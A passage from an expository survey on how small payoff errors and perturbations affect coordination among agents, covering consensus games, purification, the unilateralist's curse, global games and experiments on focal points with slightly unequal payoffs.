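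Agents may now miscount their neighbours by a factor of up to $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an agent that agrees with 11 neighbours and disagrees with 10 may count the 10 as 11 and switch, which adds one bad link. An agent that disagrees with only a few neighbours cannot make this mistake, so the first harmful switch requires about $1/\varepsilon$ bad links already in the network. A network of $n$ agents has fewer than $n^2/2$ links, so the number of bad links can grow by a factor of at most about $\varepsilon n^2$. Ehrlich's thesis proves this upper bound in the same way.

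*The Price of Uncertainty for Social Consensus* (Bai and Sun, 2026) uses a network of agents arranged in layers to show how close errors can get to this limit. Each agent is linked to everyone in the two neighbouring layers, and each layer is $1+\varepsilon/2$ times the size of the previous one. For $\varepsilon=0.2$, three successive layers might have 100, 110 and 121 agents.

Suppose the 100 are red and the rest are blue. Each agent in the middle layer has 100 red neighbours and 121 blue ones. If it overcounts the red ones by 20 percent, it sees 120 of its 221 neighbours as red, a majority, and turns red. When the whole middle layer has turned, this fixes the 11,000 bad links behind it but creates 13,310 bad links in front of it. The next layer then faces the same choice, and red spreads through the network with more bad links at its front after every layer.

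The layers grow geometrically, so in a network of $n$ agents the last layers can contain about $\varepsilon n$ agents each. When the red wave reaches these layers, its front has on the order of $\varepsilon^2n^2$ bad links, but all the agents behind it agree. Bai and Sun then send a blue wave that stops one layer earlier, then another red wave that stops earlier still, and so on. In the end the layers alternate between red and blue, and every link between them is bad, which gives about $\varepsilon n^2$ bad links in total.

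The start of this network has to launch one wave after another, and its design determines how many bad links are needed at the beginning. The 2011 construction used extra layers as a memory that switched colour between waves, and it needed about $1/\varepsilon^2$ bad links at the start. Bai and Sun's construction needs only about $1/\varepsilon$. It begins with a narrow chain of layers, some with just one agent, that gradually widens. Each agent in the layer at the end of this chain has $1/\varepsilon$ neighbours that stay red permanently, $1/\varepsilon$ that stay blue permanently, and one more neighbour further along. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10 red, 10 blue and one other, so a miscount of 10 percent is always enough to justify either colour, and the adversary can make these agents switch as often as it likes.

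Starting with $1/\varepsilon$ bad links and ending with $\varepsilon n^2$ is a rise by a factor of $\varepsilon^2n^2$. Bai and Sun also proved that no network can do worse, apart from a constant factor, so the price of uncertainty for consensus games is

$$\Theta(\varepsilon^2n^2).$$

The $\Theta$ means that the price lies between two constant multiples of this expression. The upper bound is harder to prove because agents can switch back and forth, and a small group of them can double the number of bad links that way. Counting bad links move by move therefore gives too weak a bound. The proof instead uses each agent's first harmful switch and limits how quickly the number of links per agent can grow along the sequence of these switches.

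The following table compares the known bounds for 10,000 agents and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constant factors.

| Result | Factor by which cost can rise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 lower bound | $\varepsilon n$ | 1,000 |
| 2011 lower bound | $\varepsilon^3n^2$ | 100,000 |
| Bai and Sun, exact order | $\varepsilon^2n^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| 2011 upper bound | $\varepsilon n^2$ | 10,000,000 |

The exact result holds when $\varepsilon$ is at least on the order of $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 agents. The construction also works for smaller errors, down to roughly $n^{-1/2}$, or 0.01 here, but the matching upper bound does not cover that range.

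All of these networks are designed to fail, and the adversary chooses each miscount knowing every agent's colour. It doesn't always need to control the order of moves. In the 2011 construction, it can keep any agent from switching too early by making the two colours look equally common to that agent, and Bai and Sun believe that their result also holds for any order. Much less is known about errors that aren't chosen by an adversary. Balcan and colleagues left open how much better agents would do if the errors were random.

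## Private and random errors: what each agent knows about the others

If chance sets the errors instead of an adversary, the taxis may lose nothing on average. When both respond at once to tiny bonuses, starting from fair coins, the team gets 1 if the bonuses favour the same destination and 2 if they don't. If the bonuses agree with probability $c$, the expected payoff is

$$c\times 1+(1-c)\times 2 = 2-c.$$

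Independent bonuses that are equally likely to favour either destination agree half the time, so the average stays at 1.5.

That is an average over many pairs of taxis. A pair that tosses coins does well on some days and badly on others. With fixed bonuses, half of all pairs always drive to different places, while the other half get stuck driving to the same place.

The same is true of any mixed equilibrium in a common-payoff game. If the agents' bonuses are independent, and each agent's bonus favours each action as often as its old strategy chose that action, a simultaneous update produces every outcome as often as before, so the team's average payoff stays the same. In the randomly drawn two-by-two games, independent bonuses lowered the average payoff by about 6 percent, because they favoured each action half the time and the best shared strategy usually mixes the actions in some other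 proportion.

### Purification: private errors in place of coins

Random errors can replace the coin. Suppose each taxi's bonus for driving home is equally likely to take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, where a negative bonus favours driving to work, and only that taxi knows the value. If Mobile drives home whenever its bonus is positive, Auto can't tell Mobile's behaviour from a fair coin, so Auto's best response is to drive home whenever its own bonus is positive. This is an equilibrium in which neither taxi randomises.

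Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, proved that this works for nearly all games. If every agent's payoffs receive small, independent random shocks that only that agent sees, each mixed equilibrium of the original game is the limit of equilibria in which nobody randomises. Game theorists call this purification. It answers the old objection that an agent with tied actions has no reason to choose exactly the probabilities that keep the other agents indifferent, because with the shocks a taxi almost always strictly prefers one action.

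So an equilibrium close to the coin toss still exists after the payoffs change, even if the errors favor one action on average. Let the bonuses for driving home range from $-\varepsilon$ to $3\varepsilon$. In equilibrium, each taxi drives home if its bonus is above $\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, each drives home 50.5 percent of the time, and the team gets almost exactly 1.5. But taxis that respond to the old fair coins drive home whenever their bonus is positive, which is 75 percent of the time, and the team gets 1.375. In the next round, both respond to this by driving to work for certain, and the team gets 1.

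The purified equilibrium is also very hard to stay at. Go back to bonuses between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and suppose each taxi drives home with probability $\tfrac12+x$. Driving home is now worth $2x$ less than driving to work, before any bonus. A taxi therefore drives home only if its bonus is above $2x$, and after both respond, the probability of driving home is

$$\frac12-\frac{x}{\varepsilon}$$

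as long as $x$ is no larger than $\varepsilon/2$ in either direction. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, every round makes the deviation 100 times as large and reverses it. A deviation of a tenth of a percentage point becomes ten points, and one round later both taxis always go to the same place. Smaller shocks make this worse. If the taxis take turns, deviations grow just as fast, but the taxis move apart and end up at 2.

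*Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* examines the same question for large populations whose members have slightly different payoffs. In games with two players and three actions each, learning sometimes leads to a mixed equilibrium. The outcome often depends on how the payoff differences are distributed.

### Buridan's ass: two readings of one payoff

Independent errors are a bigger problem when the agents have to choose the same action. In Jessica Taylor's *Buridan’s ass in coordination games* (2018), two players each choose X or Y. Each gets 1 if both choose X, $u$ if both choose Y, and 0 if they choose differently. The value of $u$ lies between 0 and 2, and each player sees only a private reading of it, which is equally likely to fall anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. The players can agree on a plan beforehand but can't talk once they have their readings.

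If each player chooses Y when its reading is above 1, the players mismatch half the time when $u$ is exactly 1, because each reading is equally likely to fall above or below 1. They then get 0.5 on average instead of 1. The paper's title refers to the old story of a donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay.

Taylor proved that no other plan avoids this. If the players choose independently given their readings, there is always some $u$ at which their expected payoff is at most

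$$\max(1,u)-\tfrac12,$$

which is half a unit less than they would get if they knew $u$.

To prove it, let $q(u)$ be the first player's overall chance of choosing Y when the true value is $u$. A small change in $u$ only slightly changes the distribution of readings, so $q$ is continuous whatever the player's plan. There are three cases.

- If $q(0)\ge\tfrac12$, then at $u=0$ the players get nothing whenever the first player chooses Y, so they get at most 0.5 on average. The best possible is 1.
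- If $q(2)\le\tfrac12$, then at $u=2$ they get at most 1 whenever the first player chooses X, so they get at most 1.5 on average. The best possible is 2.
- Otherwise $q$ rises from below ½ to above ½, so it equals ½ at some $u$ in between. There the players match exactly half the time, whatever the second player does, and lose at least half of a payoff that is at least 1.

The half-unit loss doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so here too the loss stays fixed as the error vanishes. Taylor points out that the proof uses only the continuity of $q$, so even players who know $u$ exactly have the same problem if their chance of choosing Y changes continuously with $u$.

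A shared random number solves the coordination problem. Suppose that, after $u$ is set, both players see the same number $R$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each player converts its reading into a score, which is 0 for readings up to $1+\varepsilon$, rises linearly to 1 over an interval of width $w$, and stays at 1 for higher readings. Each player chooses Y if $R$ is below its own score.

The two readings differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the scores differ by at most $2\varepsilon/w$. The players mismatch only if $R$ falls between the two scores, which has a probability of at most $2\varepsilon/w$. Nobody chooses Y unless $u$ is above 1, so a match always pays at least 1. When $u$ is above $1+2\varepsilon+w$, both scores are 1 and the players get the best payoff for certain. Below that, the best payoff is at most $1+2\varepsilon+w$, so the expected loss is at most

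$$2\varepsilon+w+\frac{2\varepsilon}{w}.$$

Setting $w=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ minimizes this bound, giving $2\varepsilon+2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The players then lose at most about 0.30 on average if $\varepsilon=0.01$, and at most about 0.03 if $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

Taylor extended this to every common-payoff game in which each agent sees the payoffs with errors of at most $\varepsilon$. The agents number the outcomes in advance. Each agent then gives every outcome a slice of the line from 0 to 1, with longer slices for outcomes that look better, and plays its part in the outcome whose slice contains $R$. Since the agents see nearly the same payoffs, their slices nearly coincide and they almost always pick the same outcome. The expected loss again goes to zero with $\varepsilon$. The taxis can therefore use the shared number to decide who goes where, provided that each taxi knows whether it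 is Auto or Mobile.

### Do the players need the random number?

Several commenters on Taylor's post thought that $R$ only helps against an adversary who picks $u$ to make the plan fail and can't see $R$. They reasoned that if the players know how $u$ tends to vary, they can put their threshold where $u$ rarely falls and accept an occasional failure. One commenter suggested that the players could agree on $R=0.5$ in advance.

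Taylor had already conceded in the post that players with a known prior for $u$ don't need randomness, and compared the choice to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that repeatedly splits a list around one of its items. Choosing this item to suit the expected lists makes the algorithm faster if the expectations are right, while choosing it at random works well on any list. Fixing $R=0.5$ in advance turns the plan into an ordinary pair of independent policies, and the first proof shows that any such pair fails at some $u$. Taylor added that there are reasons to care about worst cases even without a literal adversary, and another commenter argued that the true prior is usually far too complicated to write down.

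The commenters have a good case when the payoff varies freely. If $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, it lies within $\varepsilon$ of 1 with probability $\varepsilon$. When it does, players who use the obvious plan mismatch a third of the time on average, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$ this causes a mismatch in one game in 300. But ties aren't always rare coincidences, because a team is at an exact tie whenever its best shared strategy randomises.

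### Which errors hurt which tasks

Taylor's players do better when they match and the taxis do better when they split up, so the same errors affect them in opposite ways. The table below gives the payoff after one simultaneous update from fair coins. In the second column each group needs one taxi, and in the third each group is so large that it needs both.

| Tiny bonuses | Taxis should split up | Taxis should go together |
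|---|---|---|
| None, both keep tossing coins | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| For the same destination | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| For opposite destinations | 2 | 0 |

Shared errors harm teams that need to divide the work, and separate errors harm teams whose members need to make the same choice. These are the same fact, because renaming one taxi's destinations turns one game into the other, apart from a constant.

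*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) gives an example in which a team doesn't know which of two tasks it faces. Two players choose between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In one state of the world they get 1 if their choices match, and in the other they get 1 if their choices differ. Otherwise they get 0. Both states are equally likely and the players know nothing more, so they get 0.5 on average whatever they do.

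Morris and Ui then change the game very slightly. A random number $n$ is 0 with a small probability $\lambda$, and each later number is slightly less likely than the one before. Players should match if $n$ is odd and differ if it is even. At $n=0$, player 1 also has a reason of its own to choose $\alpha$ whatever player 2 does. Player 1 learns only which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains $n$, and player 2 learns only which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on does. For small $\lambda$, this tells them almost nothing about whether to match or differ.

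At $n=0$, player 1 chooses $\alpha$. If player 2 learns {0, 1}, then 0 is slightly more likely than 1, so player 2 should differ from player 1 and choose $\beta$. If player 1 learns {1, 2}, then 1 is slightly more likely than 2, so player 1 should match player 2 and choose $\beta$. The same reasoning continues through all the numbers and leaves each player only one reasonable choice at every step. In the resulting equilibrium, the players always match or differ as they should. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the payoff approaches 1, twice what it was.

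Here the team gains from private information because each player's information, though almost useless alone, is closely related to the other's. None of the original game's equilibria with independent choices is a safe prediction, because this nearby game has only one equilibrium, and it is very different from all of them.

### The unilateralist's curse

In some teams a single agent's mistake is enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider $N$ agents who can each launch an initiative alone. All of them want to launch it only if it would be good for everyone, but each estimates its value with an independent error. If the true value $V$ is negative and $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one agent launches it is

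$$1-F(-V)^N.$$

If errors are independent and normally distributed, and the initiative's true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single agent launches it 16 percent of the time, and at least one of five agents does so 58 percent of the time. If all five made the same error, the chance of a launch would still be 16 percent. One of the paper's historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, thinking that a few could do little harm.

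The curse also works in reverse. If an initiative needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic agent decides, and good initiatives fail too often.

This loss shrinks as the errors shrink, unlike the taxis' loss. An agent launches a harmful initiative only if it overestimates the value by more than the harm. If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the team loses at most $\varepsilon$, however many agents there are. If the errors are normally distributed and there are five agents, the expected loss is never more than about 0.58 standard deviations of the error. The 58 percent figure is high because the errors in that example are as large as the stakes.

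Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position should hold back enough to cancel the bias. The 58 percent falls to 16 percent if the tallest agent alone decides, and to about 3 percent if the five take a majority vote. Agents who can't communicate can require a higher estimate before acting. When the values of initiatives and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much historical progress came from people who defied their peers. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that older societies may have had too little independent action for other reasons.

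### What rational agents would do instead

The curse depends on each agent trusting its own estimate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows that this isn't an equilibrium. Suppose several scientists each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each has an independent impression that is right with probability $p > 1/2$. One scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others all follow their impressions, their silence means that they all think the paper is harmful. If there are at least three scientists, one who thinks the paper is good should then conclude that it is probably harmful and stay silent too.

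But if everyone stays silent for this reason, the others' silence no longer carries information, and a scientist who likes the paper should publish it. The symmetric equilibrium is therefore mixed. With 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time, each scientist who likes the paper publishes it with probability of about 15 percent. The following figures come from the post's formulas.

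| Who decides | Harmful paper comes out | Good paper doesn't | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | 0% | 49% |
| Each plays the mixed equilibrium | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One scientist decides alone | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Rationality helps a lot, but 15 rational scientists who can't communicate still do worse than one.

The mixed equilibrium also has the same weakness as the coin toss. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that the best shared strategy for identical agents in this situation is a Nash equilibrium, a special case of what Emmons and colleagues proved ten years later. Armstrong also noted that the equilibrium is only weak if the strategy randomises, as it does for the scientists who like the paper. If each scientist gets a tiny private reward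 for publishing and all respond at once, they all follow their impressions, and the harmful paper comes out 99 percent of the time instead of 43 percent. If the tiny reward is for silence, no paper ever comes out. Independent estimation errors lower these scientists' expected payoff in proportion to the size of the errors, but a shared bias at their equilibrium lowers it by a fixed amount, however small the bias.

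### Payoffs that are almost certainly right

Economists have also studied global games, in which chance picks the payoffs and each player observes them with slight noise. Each player is then almost certain of the payoffs, but not quite certain what the others observed. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that in games with two players and two actions each, vanishing noise forces the players to play the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action is better against an opponent equally likely to play either action.

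In a two-by-two common-payoff game with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is always the better one, though it can be the worse one when interests differ. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the losses the two players would each suffer by deviating alone. With common payoffs, deviations from either equilibrium lead to the same two mismatched outcomes, so the losses are larger at the equilibrium that pays more. In Taylor's game, risk dominance therefore selects the obvious plan of choosing Y when the reading is above 1. That plan fails only when $u$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the tie, so the two results agree.

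Small doubts spread through a chain similar to the one in Morris and Ui's example. Suppose two players get 1 if both choose X, 0.9 if both choose Y, and 0 otherwise, so both choosing Y is a strict equilibrium. The chain of numbers and partial information is the same, but player 1 is committed to X when $n=0$, which has a probability of only $\lambda$. If player 2 learns that $n$ is 0 or 1, the probability that player 1 is committed is just above one half, so player 2 chooses X. Player 1 therefore chooses X after learning that $n$ is 1 or 2, and so on, until nobody chooses Y at any number. If player 1 were committed to Y instead, that choice wouldn't spread, because player 2 wouldn't give up the higher payoff from X when the probability that player 1 chooses Y is only just above one half.

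*The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1995) defines an equilibrium as robust if every game whose payoffs are almost always the original ones has an equilibrium that produces nearly the same behaviour. Both players choosing Y is a strict equilibrium but fails this test, because the players' information is linked and doubts spread between them. According to *Refinements and higher‑order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2020), all strict equilibria survive if the agents' types become independent as the doubts vanish. If player 1 had an independent 1 percent chance of being committed to X, player 2 would always be 99 percent sure of facing a normal opponent, and both could go on choosing Y.

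Ui (1998) proved in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* that if a potential game has a unique outcome with the highest potential, that outcome is robust in a slightly weaker sense. In a common-payoff game, that outcome is the team's unique best one. The result assumes that, with probability $1-\lambda$, every agent has the original payoffs and knows its own payoffs. It also assumes that any agent whose payoffs differ has one action that is strictly best for it whatever the others do.

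Let $u_1$ be the payoff at the best outcome, $u_2$ the payoff at the second best and $u_0$ the lowest payoff. Consider the strategies that give the highest average of $u$ when the committed agents play their fixed actions. They form an equilibrium, since no normal agent can raise its own payoff without raising this average. They must also do at least as well as having every normal agent play its part in the best outcome, which gives at least $(1-\lambda)u_1+\lambda u_0$. But if the best outcome occurs with probability $\pi$, the average is at most $\pi u_1+(1-\pi)u_2$. Putting the two together gives

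$$\pi \ge 1-\lambda\,\frac{u_1-u_0}{u_1-u_2}.$$

In Ui's example, the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0. If the payoffs keep these values 99 percent of the time, some equilibrium produces the best outcome at least 96 percent of the time. Oyama and Takahashi, in *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games Revisited*, found a condition of this kind that is both necessary and sufficient. It applies when each agent has two actions, the higher action becomes more attractive as more of the others choose it, and everyone chooses the same action in the equilibrium being tested.

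Ui's $\lambda$ is the chance that someone has different payoffs, while the $\varepsilon$ of a payoff perturbation is the size of the error in the payoffs. Normal agents in Ui's theorem have no errors, which helps explain why the best outcome is safe there even though a vanishing error can ruin a team at the coin toss. The theorem also requires a unique best outcome, and the taxi game has two.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that one good equilibrium exists. *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium* (Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel, 2019) shows that, under some continuity requirements, every equilibrium of the nearby games stays close to the original one only if the original game has a single correlated equilibrium. This means there is a single stable way to play, even if an outside signal could coordinate the agents. Any game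 with two strict equilibria does not meet this condition, and most coordination problems have at least two.

These theorems also don't show how agents reach an equilibrium, and taxis that all respond at once to the same tiny bonus never reach one.

### A bias the others don't know about

In most of these models, the agents understand how the others might be mistaken. Murooka and Yamamoto (2025), in *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, dropped this assumption. Two players work on a joint project for infinitely many rounds, and each chooses how much to shirk. The average output is

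$$a-\theta(x_1+x_2),$$

where $a$ is the team's ability, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of shirking, and $\theta$ is the harm that each unit of shirking does. Both players receive the full output, but each also gets a private benefit from shirking, so this isn't quite a common-payoff game. The players know that $\theta$ is between 0.7 and 0.9 and try to learn its true value, 0.8, from noisy output.

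Now suppose that player 2 slightly overestimates the team's ability and that each player assumes the other shares their view. Murooka and Yamamoto proved that, however small the overestimate, the players' beliefs have zero probability of settling near the truth. One player ends up certain that $\theta$ is 0.7 and the other that it is 0.9.

The gap between the players' beliefs widens because each mispredicts the other's effort. Suppose player 1 comes to think that shirking does slightly less harm than player 2 thinks. Player 1 shirks more and expects player 2 to do the same. Player 2 works harder than that, so output is better than player 1 expected, and player 1 concludes that shirking does even less harm. Player 2 expected player 1 to work harder, so player 2 finds output worse than expected and concludes that shirking does more harm. As their beliefs move further apart, each predicts the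 other's effort less accurately.

If both players overestimate the team's ability by the same small amount, they learn $\theta$ almost correctly. In a similar game in *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability* (Murooka and Yamamoto, 2023), one player is slightly overoptimistic. If this optimism is common knowledge, it also leads to only a small error. Large errors come from a difference between the players that neither takes into account.

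An equilibrium with nearly correct beliefs still exists close to the old one, but it is a saddle point, like the taxis' coin-toss equilibrium. Beliefs move towards it if the players agree and away from it if they differ. Player 2's bias eventually makes the players differ, and learning then moves their beliefs away from the equilibrium.

The effect on payoffs is smaller than the effect on beliefs. With correct beliefs, each player shirks 0.2. At the extremes, one shirks 0.3 and the other 0.1, so the total and the average output stay the same. One player gains about 0.075 per round from the extra shirking and the other loses about 0.085, so the pair loses only 0.01.

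Murooka and Yamamoto doubt that real players would stay at these extremes forever, because output would keep surprising them and they might question their assumptions. In this example, the more optimistic player sees output that averages 0.1 better than expected, but the noise in each round has a standard deviation of 1, so the average surprise would take about 400 rounds to reach two standard errors.

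## Experiments with people: slightly unequal payoffs

Two people who need to make the same choice, but can't talk to each other, often pick whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point. In his example, a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store both go to an obvious place, such as the lost-and-found stand. Schelling thought this should work even if each would rather meet somewhere else, because meeting matters more to them than where they meet. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, quote his remark that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal".

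### Ten cents' difference

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how people coordinate when their payoffs differ by as little as ten cents. Two players each chose X or Y and got money only if their choices matched. In the equal version, a match paid each of them $5. In the other versions, matching on X paid player 2 a little more than player 1, and matching on Y paid player 1 a little more. The instructions, published as a web appendix, told students that their partner was an anonymous, randomly chosen classmate and that any winnings would arrive the following week.

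In an unpaid version, students in Chicago were asked to imagine choosing between the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. In the table, the prominent option is the Sears Tower or X, and the last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen player 1 and player 2 match.

| Game | Payoffs for matching | Player 1 picks prominent option | Player 2 picks prominent option | Chance of a match |
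|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers, imagined money | $100 each | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| | $100 and $101 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| | $100 and $110 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X or Y, real money | $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| | $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| | $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| | $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

If we treat $5 for a match as the common payoff, the extra ten cents is a perturbation of size 0.10. It lowers the average common payoff from about $3.20 to $1.90, which is less than the $2.50 that two players would average by tossing coins.

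This perturbation is harmless for a pair that already chooses X together, since either player would lose at least $5 by switching. But strangers who play once have no established choice to stick to, so they have to predict each other, and the ten cents changes their predictions.

### Level-k reasoning

Crawford and colleagues' main explanation is level-k reasoning. It starts from a naive "level-0" player, who may exist only in the other players' minds. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In their model, the level-0 player is slightly more likely to choose the option that pays it more, and uses the label only if the payoffs are equal.

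Suppose a level-0 player picks its own favourite 52 percent of the time. Player 1, reasoning at level 1, then expects player 2 to choose X, player 2's favourite, with probability 0.52. In the ten-cent game, X has an expected payoff of $0.52\times5=2.60$ for player 1 and Y has $0.48\times5.10\approx2.45$, so player 1 chooses X. Player 2 reasons in the same way and chooses Y, so they fail to coordinate. With payoffs of $5 and $6, the expected payoff of Y rises to $0.48\times6=2.88$, which is more than that of X, so player 1 chooses Y. Player 2 chooses X, and they fail to coordinate again.

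This explains why most players in the table choose their partner's favourite when the difference is ten cents but their own when it is a dollar or more. The explanation works only if the level-0 player picks its own favourite between 50.5 and 54.5 percent of the time. If 70 percent of people are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, the predicted choices are within about ten percentage points of the observed ones in all three unequal paid games. Two players then match only if they are at different levels, which happens 42 percent of the time. In the equal game, the model predicts that everyone chooses X, but only 76 percent did.

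Two level-1 players best-respond simultaneously, like the taxis that both abandon their coin tosses at once, except that the strategies the players respond to are only imagined. The imagined level-0 player is also close to the mixed equilibrium, so a level-1 player is nearly indifferent between the options and ten cents can change the choice.

### Higher stakes

People might ignore a small conflict if they had more to lose. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested this with 288 students, 48 in each of six treatments. Each student played once, choosing between slips of paper marked A and B.

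| Stakes | Equal payoffs | Chance of a match | Unequal payoffs | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | £0.50 each | 74.6% | £0.50 and £0.60 | 49.7% |
| Medium | £5 each | 71.6% | £5 and £6 | 50.0% |
| High | £15 each | 95.8% | £15 and £18 | 49.7% |

With equal payoffs and high stakes, 47 of the 48 students chose A. With unequal payoffs, tripling the stakes made no difference, and the students' choices looked like coin tosses.

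The level-k model correctly predicts that tripling all the payoffs has no effect in the unequal games, because tripling doesn't change anyone's best response. For the same reason, it wrongly predicts no effect in the equal games. The 70–30 mix of levels also fits these students poorly. It implies that 70 percent would choose their own favourite, but only 70 of 144, or 49 percent, did. An even mix would fit better, but then the mix would have to change from one experiment to the next.

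The experiment raised the payoff difference from ten pence to £3 as it raised the stakes. A referee suggested comparing payoffs of £5 and £6 with payoffs of £15 and £16, which would show whether a fixed difference of £1 matters less when more money is at stake. Parravano and Poulsen left that comparison for future work.

### Team reasoning

The main rival explanation of focal points is team reasoning. A team reasoner asks what the two players should do, rather than what the other player will do, and follows a rule that would work well if both followed it. "Choose the option that stands out" is such a rule. This explains why people match so often when payoffs are equal, but the rule would work just as well with ten cents added to one side.

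Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, point out that we can't defend the theory by supposing that some team reasoners are naive, because anyone clever enough to use a label when payoffs are equal should also be able to use it when payoffs are slightly unequal.

Level-k reasoning also fails in some cases. In another of the 2008 games, players chose among three slices of a pie, one of them a different colour. Faillo and colleagues list four versions with unequal payoffs.

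| Payoffs on the two similar slices | Payoffs on the odd slice | Players choosing the odd slice |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5 and 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 90% |
| 10, 5 and 5, 10 | 5, 5 | 83% |
| 6, 5 and 5, 6 | 7, 5 | 29% |
| 6, 7 and 7, 6 | 7, 5 | 7% |

Team reasoning predicts that players will choose the odd slice in all four versions. In the first two, level-k reasoning predicts that nobody will, since level-0 players choose their own favourite and everyone else tries to match someone who does. Yet nearly everyone chose it, even when this meant giving up a chance of getting 10. So a label can still help players coordinate when their interests conflict. Here it did so when it marked an option that treated them equally, but not when it marked one that favoured player 1.

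Faillo and colleagues then ran 18 games without special colours. Players were more likely to reason as a team if the best option for the team was also the most equal one. They were less likely to do so if both players would have preferred either of the other options, provided they could agree on one.

That second obstacle can arise even when the players' payoffs are identical. Suppose four options pay both players 10 for a match, a fifth pays both 9, and no label separates the first four. The fifth is the best choice, for the same reason that red was in the game with three interchangeable colours. Faillo and colleagues describe an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley and others with games of this kind. Large majorities in Amsterdam chose the better option, but people in Nottingham chose all the options about equally often. The Amsterdam students had also played games in which the focal point was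 an odd one out, which may have given them the idea of looking for one here.

### What players wrote to their partners

Because choices alone rarely reveal how someone reasoned, van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, put 142 students in groups of two and had each send their partner a suggested choice with a written explanation. The computer then picked one partner's final decision for the group, so students who wanted to influence their partner's decision had a reason to explain fully.

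The suggested choices matched 93 percent of the time when payoffs were equal and 49 percent of the time when they differed by the equivalent of four euro cents. Research assistants found label-based team reasoning in 47 of 105 messages explaining choices in the equal game, but in only 6 of 112 for the slightly unequal one. In 70 of the 92 messages about the unequal game that showed some strategic reasoning, the writer started by assuming that a naive player would go for the higher payoff.

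One student thought four cents was a small enough amount to give up, expected the other group to agree, and so suggested taking the option that paid their own group more. Another student, in a game with a larger payoff difference, suggested taking the option that paid the other group more and added, "I hope they don't think as laterally as we do".

This is the best direct evidence that a small inequality changes how people think about the game, although about a quarter of the possible messages were blank and students may not have written down everything they considered. It also casts doubt on part of the 2008 result. With the same payoffs of 5 and 5.1, about 55 percent of van Elten and Penczynski's students suggested their own favourite, whereas about three quarters of players in 2008 chose their partner's. The drop in coordination has appeared repeatedly, but the tendency to choose the partner's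 favourite when payoffs differ by ten cents, which pushed the match rate below 50 percent, may not be reliable.

### Making the label or the common interest more prominent

If small conflicts draw attention away from the label, a more prominent label might bring it back. Rojo Arjona and colleagues used pies with one red slice and between one and ten white ones, so the red slice stood out more as the number of white slices grew. One white slice had the reverse of the red slice's payoffs, and any others had the same payoffs as the red one. These were the chances of a match among 210 students, who each saw only one kind of pie.

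| Payoffs | 2 slices | 11 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 each | 58% | 85% |
| 10.1 and 10 | 50% | 61% |
| 15 and 6 | 49% | 57% |

The more prominent label helped in all three games, but helped most when there was no conflict. A difference of 0.1 lowered the match rate by 8 percentage points with two slices and by 24 with eleven.

Experience with other pies had a larger effect on choices. In a second experiment, 98 students saw every kind of pie in random order. When the pie had two slices, with payoffs of 10.1 and 10, they chose red 85 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for students who saw only two-slice pies. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think that students learned to use the red slice where it was obvious and then applied the idea to pies where it was less obvious, much as the Amsterdam students may have done.

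A 2021 experiment by Stefan Penczynski and others tried to make the common interest more visible by splitting each payoff into parts, to highlight what both players stood to gain from matching. Coordination improved when the shared part was very prominent, but the players' conflict of interest still reduced it somewhat.

### The traveler's dilemma with real players

In theory, small private bonuses should do far more harm than this in the traveler's dilemma, because best responses lead step by step to the lowest possible claim. But according to Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), which cites a 1999 study by Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt, people's claims can be far from this equilibrium when the bonus is small and converge to it when the bonus is large.

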